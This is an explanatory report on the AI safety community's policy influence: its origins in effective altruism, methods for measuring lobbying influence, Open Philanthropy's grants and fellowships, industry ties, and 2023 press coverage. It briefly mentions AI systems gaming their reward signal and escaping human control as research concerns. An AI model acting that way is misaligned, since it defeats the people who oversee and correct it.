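# How Influential Is the AI Safety Community in Policy? Perceptions, Industry Lobbying and the Press

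## What is the AI safety community, and what does it mean to call it influential?

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, nonprofits, funders and advocates whose main concern is severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Its members publish technical research, train newcomers, brief legislators and campaign for rules on frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models yet built. Since 2023, politicians, reporters and companies have variously described it as a hidden power in AI policy, a defeated cause and a national threat. Much of its money comes from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, and people often use the two names interchangeably in political argument. The names shouldn't be treated as synonyms, and "influence" is harder to define than either.

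The AI safety community has no formal membership. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, the law professor Frazier (2024) compared belonging to it to being a progressive or a conservative, because people belong by sharing its concerns. He included people who mainly fear that AI will worsen existing social problems, which makes the community much larger than if it covered only those who worry about catastrophe. Any claim about the community's influence depends partly on whom the speaker includes.

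### Effective altruists, longtermists and rationalists

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with money and time. An AFP explainer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, traces it to the philosopher Peter Singer. He argued in 1972 that people who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also make sacrifices for strangers abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which analyzes how much good charities do. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which asks people to give at least a tenth of their income. The movement's main causes are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risks, including pandemics and AI.

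Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future should be a leading moral priority, because so many people could live in it. Extinction would mean losing every life that might have followed, so longtermists think even a small chance of it is worth a great deal of effort to reduce. MacAskill and other EA philosophers developed the idea, which became central to the movement. But AI safety doesn't depend on longtermism, since someone who expects dangerous AI soon can worry about it purely for the sake of people now alive. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, call "long term" an inaccurate label because loss of control could do significant harm within a decade.

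The rationalist community grew up online around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who was arguing in the 2000s that an AI far more intelligent than people might kill everyone. Rationalists emphasize reasoning from evidence and attaching probabilities to beliefs. The community shares many members and ideas with EA, including the conviction that preventing human extinction should be a top priority. But EA grew out of charity, while rationalists were preoccupied with AI from early on.

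AI safety drew its first ideas from these circles. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and then to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned broad fears into engineering tasks, such as stopping a system from gaming its reward signal. They judge that EA has heavily influenced the field's direction. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, add older sources, including safety engineering, and report that the field broadened after critics said its EA, longtermist and rationalist ties excluded outsiders.

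Many people now work on AI safety without being effective altruists. Frazier treats effective altruism (EA) as one of several routes into the AI safety community and finds computer scientists, law professors and employees of AI developers among its members. Roytburg and Miller counted 9,634 authors whose papers at major conferences between 2020 and 2025 matched safety keywords and no ethics keywords. They did not measure how many of these authors belong to EA, but researchers can publish on safety topics, such as whether a model stays reliable on unfamiliar data, without sharing EA's views on charity.

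Most EA money has gone to causes other than AI safety, though this is changing fast. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) roughly estimates that the movement's funders and fundraisers sent about 50 percent of their 2025 money to global health, 30 percent to catastrophic risks and 10 percent to animal welfare. Most of the catastrophic-risk money came from Coefficient Giving, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It put about half of its 2025 giving into catastrophic risks, compared with about 10 percent across the other funders.

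The 2026 figures may overturn the generalization. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) forecasts grants that approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, so global health funding is growing too.

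Whether all of this is "EA money" is debatable. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025), a post on the movement's forum, objected that being an EA funder is a matter of degree and that totals depend on whom the analyst includes. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) lists campaigns for more housing, which few people would consider an EA cause, among its biggest wins.

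### AI safety and AI ethics

AI ethics, a neighboring field, focuses on harms AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions in hiring, credit or policing. Its researchers tend to see these harms as the product of unequal societies, while safety researchers more often see a technical failure to control a system. Some ethics researchers argue that talk of extinction diverts money and attention from people AI is hurting now. The disagreement became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of the most powerful models for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, and critics from the ethics side objected that it focused on speculative risks.

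The split also appears in who writes papers with whom. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences by keyword and found that 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one group. But 51 percent of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. A single stray keyword was enough to count an author as mixed, so that figure probably overstates how many work across both fields, but it does suggest that the two camps are not fully separate.

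Bristow and colleagues trace the disagreement between the two sides to how likely people think AI agents are to escape human control. They also note that both sides support many of the same policy proposals, which makes influence harder to judge. If a legislature requires companies to test their models and publish the results, both communities get something they wanted, and the text of the law will not show whose work influenced it.

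### Influence as a difference in outcomes

To say that a group influenced a policy is to claim that the outcome would have been different without the group. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) uses a similar definition, in which influence is a causal relation between what an actor wants and what happens. A group might use grants, meetings, and former staff in government jobs to change an outcome, but having these is not itself influence.

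Influence is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened if the group had not acted. Dür lists further complications. A group can work through several channels: it can lobby officials directly, sway public opinion, or help choose the officials, and businesses also have influence because governments want their investment. A group may work only to block an opponent, so its success looks like no change. It may also lobby early, while officials are still drafting a proposal, so someone who looks only at the final vote will miss the lobbying. Researchers have three standard ways to deal with the missing comparison, and each can fail for a different reason.

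The simplest method is to ask people. A survey can ask groups to rate their own influence, or ask officials, rivals and outside experts to name the groups that matter. This measures perceived influence, which Dür calls attributed influence. An informed respondent may take account of every channel at once, including private ones, but the method cannot separate power from a reputation for power. Respondents also have motives to distort their answers. A lobbyist may boast to please members or claim weakness to avoid provoking a counter-lobby, and a rival may exaggerate an opponent's strength to create a backlash. In European trade policy, Dür reports, nongovernmental organizations and business lobbyists each complained about the other's influence.

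Preference attainment replaces opinion with distance: how close did the policy come to what the group wanted? Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, place every position on a scale from 0 to 100 and compute

attainment = |ideal − status quo| − |ideal − result|

where the vertical bars mean distance, ignoring the sign. The status quo here is the policy that would hold if no new law passed. A positive score means that the decision moved policy toward the group, and a negative score means that it moved policy away.

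The status quo term matters because two actors can end up equally far from their ideal policies even though one has gained and the other has lost. In the paper's illustration, one actor wants 20, another wants 50, and the result is 35, so both end up 15 points from their ideal. But if the status quo was 20, the first actor has lost 15 points and the second has gained 15. The paper also applies the formula to a real dispute over tire noise. Manufacturers wanted to keep the existing limits (0), and environmental groups wanted the strictest limit (100). The result was about 75, so the environmental groups score +75 and the manufacturers −75. Across 112 such issues in the European Union, citizen groups averaged about +25 and business about −2, even though business positions tended to be closer to the final laws.

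Those scores measure success, and the method's main limitation is that success need not be influence. As Dür and colleagues say, an actor can get its way with no help from its own lobbying. The method also depends on knowing what a group really wants, and groups often ask for more than they expect to get. Finally, an unweighted average counts trivial and vital clauses equally, so a group that wins on the fifth of the issues it cares about most and loses the rest will score low.

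Process tracing tries to recover the causal chain behind a single decision. The researcher establishes what the group wanted, whom it reached, how those officials responded and whether its ideas appeared in the result, then tests rival explanations. Done well, this comes closest to measuring influence as it is defined. But it needs evidence for every link, and private conversations leave gaps that a strict researcher may take as proof that nothing happened. Interviews fill some of these gaps, but interviewees have the same motives to exaggerate or play down influence that distort surveys. Researchers also have no agreed standard for judging how much influence a group had. Dür cites a study of an oil companies' forum that blocked a European compensation fund it had vehemently opposed. The study still rated the forum's influence as slight, because it touched only technical questions. And each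 case takes so much work that researchers study only a few, usually the most contentious.

These measures can give very different results for the same groups. *Lobbying Influence* (Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi, 2021) surveyed 312 organizations active in Swiss energy policy, asking each to rate its own influence and to name others that were influential. It then measured attainment by comparing the organizations' stated positions with parliament's decisions on 44 items. Self-ratings and reputation agreed modestly, but reputation and attainment showed no common trend. Organizations with larger political budgets had better reputations but were slightly less likely to get what they asked for. Swiss energy policy is very different from AI policy in Washington, and the attainment measure was a simple match that did not account for the status quo. Still, the findings are a clear reason not to infer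 a group's policy results from its reputation.

### A worked example, with luck in it

This example uses two invented nonprofits, Harbor and Lantern, and a policy scale from 0 to 100. A score of 0 means AI developers have no duties, and 100 means licensing, which requires developers to get government permission before building or releasing certain models. Current policy is at 20.

Harbor wants 90. It hosts conferences and appears constantly in the press, and 40 of 50 congressional staffers name it as influential. The legislature then passes a law that trims the existing duties to 15. Suppose industry had pushed for complete repeal and would have won if Harbor had not persuaded one committee chair to keep a reporting rule.

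Lantern, which has two employees, wants 60. Two of the 50 staffers have heard enough about it to name it. On a separate bill the result is exactly 60, because national security officials had already chosen that rule for their own reasons, and Lantern's letter of support had no effect.

| | Harbor | Lantern |
|---|---|---|
| Staffers who name it | 40 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Ideal | 90 | 60 |
| Status quo | 20 | 20 |
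| Result | 15 | 60 |
| Result without the group | 0 | 60 |
| Attainment | 70 − 75 = −5 | 40 − 0 = +40 |
| Influence | 90 − 75 = +15 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Luck | 70 − 90 = −20 | 40 − 0 = +40 |

The influence row uses the attainment formula but replaces the status quo with the result without the group. The rest of the attainment score is luck, the movement that would have happened anyway, so luck and influence add up to attainment in both columns. Harbor had a high reputation and a negative attainment score, but it did have some influence, all of it defensive. Lantern got everything it wanted but had no influence. In real cases, nobody can fill in the "result without the group" row directly, so researchers try to estimate it through process tracing. Dür expects process tracing to understate influence and attainment to overstate it, and so recommends using both, but admits that researchers must then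 decide what to do when the two methods give conflicting results.

*Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) takes the term "luck" from the political theorist Brian Barry, who defines it as "the probability of getting what you want without trying". Decisiveness is how much that probability rises if you do try, and power is the range of opposition you can overcome. If Mexico's interests happen to be closer to those of the United States than Costa Rica's are, Mexico will see more outcomes it likes, which makes it luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful. By this standard, a win under a government that already agreed with the AI safety community is weak evidence of the community's power, weaker than a smaller win against a hostile government would be.

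Luck is harder to classify when it is consistent. The political scientist Keith Dowding calls some groups "systematically lucky" because they regularly get what they want from the way society is arranged; his main example is capitalists under capitalism. Lukes and Haglund reply that a steady match between a group's interests and public policy can't plausibly be chance alone, and that calling it luck hides the political choices behind it. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) gives their argument some support. It surveyed interest group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic and found that larger organizations reported getting more of what they wanted even when they lobbied little. These are leaders' own impressions, but they suggest that measuring lobbying effort alone will miss some of the advantage that large organizations have.

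The same problem arises with friendly officials. When a government adviser already shares the AI safety community's fears, a favorable decision looks like luck on Barry's definition, because the community didn't have to persuade anyone. But if the community's grants or fellowships helped that adviser get the job, the agreement is partly a result of its earlier work. How much depends on whether the adviser would have held the same post and opinions without that help.

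## How did the community get money and people into policy institutions?

Open Philanthropy was funding AI policy work in Washington years before most members of Congress took an interest in AI. It funded think tanks that advised the government, and later paid people to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. These institutions accepted the help because they were short of money or of staff who understood the technology. In Britain, the community's ideas reached government more directly, through a few government appointments in 2023.

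### Paying for advice in advance

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a five-year grant of $55 million to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The foundation explained in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that it expected demands for government action to grow as AI improved, and thought the effects would depend on details nobody could yet foresee. So it paid for people who could advise officials when the time came, instead of backing a particular law. It also thought national security officials cared too much about having the best technology and too little about accidents and arms races.

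Open Philanthropy also listed reservations, including that CSET might draw attention to AI and prompt regulation too early, which could do harm. This is the foundation's own account of its motives, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that it already had a regulatory plan in 2019.

CSET's first director was Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Open Philanthropy believed that defense and intelligence officials respected him and that he broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good. His founding team included a former CIA analyst, a former chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy. Officials had reasons unrelated to effective altruism to listen to most of these people. CSET said that by 2021 it had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced more than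 120 reports.

A large donor can shape a think tank's work just by choosing which subjects to fund. In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), CSET and the research organization RAND both said that funders did not influence their conclusions. That may well be true, but a grant to study catastrophic AI risk still increases the number of experts on the subject, whatever they conclude.

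The table shows Politico's figures from October 2023 alongside those of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna fund many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends.

| Date | Recipient | Funder's figure | Politico's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55,000,000 | $55 million |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8,000,000 | – |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38,920,000 | $42 million |
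| January 2022 | Fellowship that became Horizon | $2,869,940 | nearly $3 million |
| November 2022 | Center for AI Safety | $5,160,000 | $5.2 million |
| April 2023 | Center for AI Safety | $4,025,729 | – |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5,500,000 | $5.5 million |
| May 2023 | RAND, for biosecurity | $14,000,000 | $10 million |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10,500,000 | – |
| October 2023 | Center for AI Safety | $1,866,559 | – |

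CSET and Politico both put CSET's 2021 funding increase at $42 million. Neither the January grant that Good Ventures lists nor the larger one in its *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* matches that figure. But the three grants total about $102 million, which is consistent with CSET's statement that it had more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025.

RAND's total for 2023 was about $30 million, nearly twice what Politico reported, though the last gift came in the same month as the article. Matheny, by then RAND's chief executive, could spend all of it at his discretion. He put the April money into a policy training program and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. The Good Ventures entry for the biosecurity gift and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*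 describe the same arrangement. Open Philanthropy was backing Matheny as much as the institution. In 2019 it had said it would reconsider its support for CSET if he left. He left for the Biden White House in 2021, but the foundation still funded CSET again that August.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and advocacy on existential risk, received about $11 million in three grants. Politico mentioned only the first, which Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* records a second, made five months later. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant (October 2023)* describes the third as an "exit grant" to cover about a year of operations. So Open Philanthropy was winding down its support for one of the community's most visible advocacy groups just as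 reporters began to write about the connection.

Other donors were arriving by then. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described three new groups. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy got its money from a research group that Open Philanthropy had funded. But the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend said he was funding Americans for Responsible Innovation himself, and the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute relied at first on anonymous donors from technology and finance. Gastfriend and the institute's founder, Daniel Colson, had both previously organized for effective altruism. The Center for AI Safety had also just registered its first federal lobbyist, a sign that parts of the community were moving from advising officials to pressing them for particular laws.

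### How outside money pays for people in government

Supporters and critics of the network told Politico that it grew largely because Washington had few staff with technical expertise. Fellowships give offices this expertise at little or no cost. Open Philanthropy invited applications for full-time, fully funded posts lasting six or twelve months, and offered training, mentors and help finding a host.

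Of the 15 fellows in the 2022 cohort, Open Philanthropy lists ten at think tanks and other nonprofits, three at executive agencies and two in the Senate, one of them in the office of Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat. The program cost about $191,000 per fellow, including administration. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a new nonprofit, then took over the program. When Politico asked how much Open Philanthropy had given for Horizon fellows since the first grant, spokesman Mike Levine would not say. Tax filings give some idea of the amount. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023, about four times the cost of the first cohort.

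Politico reported that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows in federal agencies and on Capitol Hill, but the part about Capitol Hill looks wrong. The regulations in eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* define a federal agency to include executive departments, courts and a few legislative bodies such as the Library of Congress, but they don't name the offices of senators or representatives.

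The Act lets nonprofits lend staff to the agencies it does cover. A nonprofit must first show the agency that one of its main functions is to provide advice, research, training or similar services to governments or universities. The person on loan must have held a career position at the nonprofit for at least 90 days. The two organizations then sign an agreement for up to two years, which they can extend by two more. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, a guide from the federal personnel office, explains that the agency may pay all, some or none of the cost, so a nonprofit can fund the whole placement. The person on loan must still obey federal conflict-of-interest law, which bars work on matters in which the nonprofit has a financial interest.

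Congress has its own rules on privately paid fellows. The House generally forbids private payment for official work, but the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) makes an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and give no undue advantage to special interests. Members should not assign fellows duties that would benefit the sponsor, even indirectly. Under Senate Ethics Committee guidance (2021), the supervising senator decides whether a program is mainly educational. Senate offices must also report who pays a fellow and how much. The House had no such requirement in 2016, when the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight asked for one in *Congress: Amend House Rules on Congressional Fellows*.

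These rules are easiest to apply to a company. The watchdog's *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* quotes a Senate ban on work related to the interests of the "company or industry" that provides the money. An oil company's employee, for example, shouldn't help write an oil tax. The rules are harder to apply to a foundation that wants certain risks taken seriously but has no product to sell. Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the same watchdog, argued in Politico that fellows should stay away from any issue on which their funder has policy interests. That standard would probably rule out much of the work that congressional offices want policy fellows to do.

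Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program pursued no policy goals and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Politico found an August 2022 document that partly undercuts his reply. In it, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also promised "ideological diversity" and required no particular worldview. The foundation probably hoped to attract people with its concerns without requiring applicants to share them.

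By October 2023, Horizon fellows worked for Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation. Another fellow had come directly from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed a licensing system. Blumenthal's office would not say whether the fellow was working on that plan. Young's office said that its fellow specialized in biosecurity and had little to do with AI, and Heinrich's said that senior aides supervised its fellow. These jobs gave the fellows access to people who were writing policy, but this doesn't show that any fellow changed a bill.

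### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Open Philanthropy also had close ties to two companies that new AI rules would cover. In March 2017 it recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) says the foundation valued a partnership with OpenAI more than the money's direct effects. Holden Karnofsky, its executive director, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee safety. The page discloses that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

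The Amodeis later helped found Anthropic, where Dario became chief executive and Daniela, by then Karnofsky's wife, became president. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in the company in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy officer who had investigated the first CSET grant, held one of Anthropic's four board seats when Politico wrote about the network. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's own software company, Asana, in 2016. Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI, and CSET's Toner sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023.

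Another link was the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the five trustees as having no financial interest in the company. The first five included Matheny, Christiano and Zach Robinson, then interim head of Effective Ventures US, an effective altruist organization. Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong.

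Some of these connections are older than Open Philanthropy's grants. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, write that Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who became their first investor. People who worried about advanced AI had for years belonged to the same small circle as those who wanted to build it.

The ties differ in how much money was at stake. Levine told Politico that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz had one and promised to put any returns into philanthropy. There is a separate dispute about whether these relationships biased the community's policy advice toward the companies.

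### Two public letters

Most people first heard of the community's fears through the news, and fellowships and grants had little to do with it. In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training more powerful systems. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, both signed it. No leading lab paused, but the letter got the possibility of catastrophe into the news around the world.

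In May, the Center for AI Safety followed with a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement included no policy proposal, so people who disagreed about a pause or licensing could all sign it. It was much harder to call the fear of extinction a fringe view after the people building the systems had endorsed the statement.

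Open letters about AI were not new in 2023. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes two from 2015, one on safe and beneficial AI that collected more than 8,000 signatures and another against autonomous weapons. But in 2023 millions of people had recently tried ChatGPT, and politicians wanted to know what to think about it.

### Britain's taskforce and summit

British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023, and in June his government appointed Ian Hogarth to lead a new AI taskforce with £100 million of public money. Hogarth was a technology investor who had argued in the *Financial Times* that April for slowing the race to build what he called "God-like AI". He reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

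The government renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. Its advisory board included Bengio, Christiano (who was also an Anthropic trustee) and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The Center for AI Safety was among its first partners. People who shared the community's concerns were helping to run a government body in London within months, whereas in Washington the community had spent years placing junior and mid-career staff.

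On November 1 and 2, Sunak hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Sunak also turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute.

Politico had reported in October that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. The taskforce studied and tested models but had no power to stop a release, so "regulate" is the wrong word. The Bletchley declaration imposed no legal duties either. Still, the community had gained official recognition of its main concern and a well-funded public body to work on it. It is uncertain how much of this was the community's own doing, because Sunak also wanted Britain to become a center for AI safety, which was luck for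 the community in Barry's sense.

### Why a small group got a hearing

Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognized experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. They have used it to explain, for example, how nuclear scientists and strategists shaped the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Belfield applied the term to AI. He worked at a Cambridge center that studies existential risk, so he was writing partly about his own colleagues. But his "AI community" was much broader than the AI safety community and included AI researchers and campaigners generally from 2013 to 2019, among them Google employees who protested against military contracts.

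Two later works explain what held the narrower group together. Campos and Schiff add transhumanism to its rationalist and effective altruist roots, and describe an elite-led project with close ties to major donors, unlike the mass movements behind causes such as climate change. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied the community's online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another because the community both produces ideas about which problems matter and recruits people to work on them. Members then take those ideas into companies, universities and policy organizations. This explains how a few thousand people could deliver a consistent message in many places at once, though the study doesn't measure whether officials changed their minds.

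The political scientist Mai'a Cross identified five conditions under which such a community is more likely to persuade. Belfield judged that all five broadly favored AI researchers and campaigners in 2020. Three of them clearly held for the AI safety community in 2023.

One of Cross's conditions is that the issue must be uncertain and salient. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, AI was in the news every day, and experts disagreed about what would come next. Another condition is access to decision-makers, which the community also had. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, wrote that he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He testified to a Senate panel in September, and Senator Mitt Romney said that the testimony he heard had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Timing also helped. Experts have the most influence when they arrive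 early, or while a question is still mainly technical, and in 2023 Congress was still deciding what an AI law should cover.

The AI safety community only partly met the condition that Cross calls policy field coherence, which requires respected quantitative data, an issue that involves technical systems, and goals that fit the norms of existing institutions. AI is a technical issue, and warnings about AI-assisted bioweapons suited agencies that already worked on weapons. But there was little data on loss of control. Belfield had noticed a similar gap in the campaign against autonomous weapons, which could not measure harm from weapons that armies had not yet used. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, raised the same problem in Politico, asking how likely the predicted catastrophes were and how anyone knew.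 Advocates working on biased algorithms could answer such questions with measured error rates.

Cross's remaining condition is that the experts be credible and more cohesive than their competitors. The safety community had Hinton and Bengio, but Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and an equally eminent researcher, called the idea that AI might kill humanity "preposterous". The community's allies also split over policy. Altman urged Congress to license advanced AI, while Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". The community probably still looked more united than its opponents in 2023, partly because few of them had organized against it yet. Belfield had warned that the window for influence might already be shrinking, as he expected AI to lose its novelty and become more political.

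## How did press coverage in 2023 present the community as a power in policy?

Starting in September 2023, Politico ran a series of articles that presented effective altruists as a hidden power in AI policy. Other outlets repeated the story within days, some without new reporting and several in stronger words than Politico's. The coverage documented many ties through money, jobs and friendships, but offered much less evidence that any of these had changed a policy. The best evidence concerned a White House order rather than the congressional fellows featured in the first American article.

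### From London to Washington

British policy on AI changed quickly in 2023. In March the government proposed leaving AI to existing regulators, with no new law for the time being. By September it had a taskforce on frontier models and was planning the Bletchley summit. Laurie Clarke offered an explanation that month in Politico's European edition, in *How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*. Several people with ties to the community did advise or work with the taskforce, but "shaping" implies that Sunak would have acted differently without them, which is harder to establish. By December, *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023), an opinion piece in the British online magazine Spiked, had made the stronger claim that "the weirdos have captured Westminster".

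Brendan Bordelon, who covers the technology industry's lobbying for Politico, did most of the reporting on the community's influence in Washington. His first article, on October 13, described the network of grants and fellows. In mid-December he reported that RAND had helped write President Biden's executive order on AI. Another article, around the turn of the year, described a culture clash between effective altruists and the rest of Washington, and one in February 2024 covered the community's growing lobbying.

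The claims became broader as the series went on. The culture-clash article, which VentureBeat quoted in January, described a "small army" of effective altruists "dominating how the White House, Congress and think tanks approach the technology". An anonymous biosecurity researcher called the funders' work "an epic infiltration".

Other outlets also made stronger claims. Four days after the first article, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". "Covertly" is hard to defend, because Open Philanthropy published its grants and listed where the first fellows went, though it would not give Politico a figure for later fellows. The Washington Examiner's headline, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, presents the placements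 and the influence as one achievement.

Fortune and the Examiner both repeated the claim by Politico's Bordelon that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act covers fellows on Capitol Hill. The claim looks like a small legal error, and its repetition suggests that both outlets were probably relying on Politico. A reader who saw all three articles might have thought that three newsrooms had investigated the fellowships independently.

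Matsakis did her own reporting for Semafor. She found that Colson's Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which was about two months old, had already met two dozen lawmakers, and that Axios and Vox had picked up its research and polling. She kept her opinion in a separate, labeled part of the article, where she argued that lawmakers should also hear from people outside the movement's "bubble". But she also called Open Philanthropy a leading backer of technology policy work, citing the more than $330 million it had spent to prevent harm from future AI models. That total covers much more than policy, including a $30 million grant to the AI developer OpenAI.

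### What the October 13 article could show

The table sets out the main claims in Bordelon's first article, the evidence for each and the replies.

| Claim | Evidence | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's money put fellows in offices that were writing AI policy | Fellows with four senators, two congressional committees and the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security | The Senate offices that answered described limited duties |
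| The fellows worked on AI policy | Their placements; one had come straight from OpenAI | Young's fellow specialized in biosecurity; senior aides supervised Heinrich's; Blumenthal's office would not say |
| The network was pushing Congress toward long-term risks | The funders' stated priorities, and critics such as Venkatasubramanian | Horizon said it pursued no policy goals |
| The arrangement was a conflict of interest | Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the opinion of Stretton, the congressional watchdog | Open Philanthropy said its OpenAI grant bought no shares |
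| The network "took over Washington" | Nothing beyond the rows above | – |

There is good evidence for the placements, and they were useful positions for anyone who wanted to affect AI law. But calling them a takeover assumes that the fellows shared the foundation's priorities, that they worked on the relevant bills, that they changed what senators did, and that this happened in enough offices to amount to control. The evidence for the first two assumptions is mixed. On the other two, the article gave no example of a clause, a vote or a hearing that a fellow had changed.

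Fellows may also have ended up in important offices because senators who plan to write AI bills have more use for someone who understands AI. Horizon lets fellows and offices choose each other, so its fellows would tend to work for the senators leading on AI even if the fellows had no influence on them. Still, any influence they did have would matter most in these offices.

The offices' replies also deserve some suspicion, since senators would be reluctant to admit that an outsider paid by a donor is drafting legislation. And a junior aide can have influence without drafting anything, by writing the memo a senator reads before a hearing or suggesting whom to invite. Still, an office's motive to play down a fellow's role doesn't show that the role was large.

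The critics in Bordelon's reporting made different complaints, neither of which is evidence that the fellows got their way. Venkatasubramanian described a push to make long-term risk "the only thing we should care about". Stretton objected on ethical grounds, and the Examiner quotes him as saying, "We have [the] AI [industry] inserting its staffers into Congress". The word "industry" is an editor's insertion, which matters because the money came from a foundation whose main donor had invested in an AI company, not from the company itself. Stretton's objection would hold even if every fellow had been ignored, since conflict-of-interest rules are meant to prevent the opportunity for abuse.

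Horizon gave its fullest answer at the end of November. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), its director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that fellows and their hosts decided what the fellows worked on, and that Horizon turned down donors who wanted to fund fellows to influence particular policies. He described projects on auditing AI tools for fairness and on Russian biotechnology research, and a fellow who had helped run the government's free Covid test and mask program. He chose these examples himself, but they fit poorly with the idea that the program was devoted to AI catastrophe. His rule about donors is weaker than it looks, because a foundation that wants officials to think more about catastrophic risk in general could satisfy it without asking for any particular policy.

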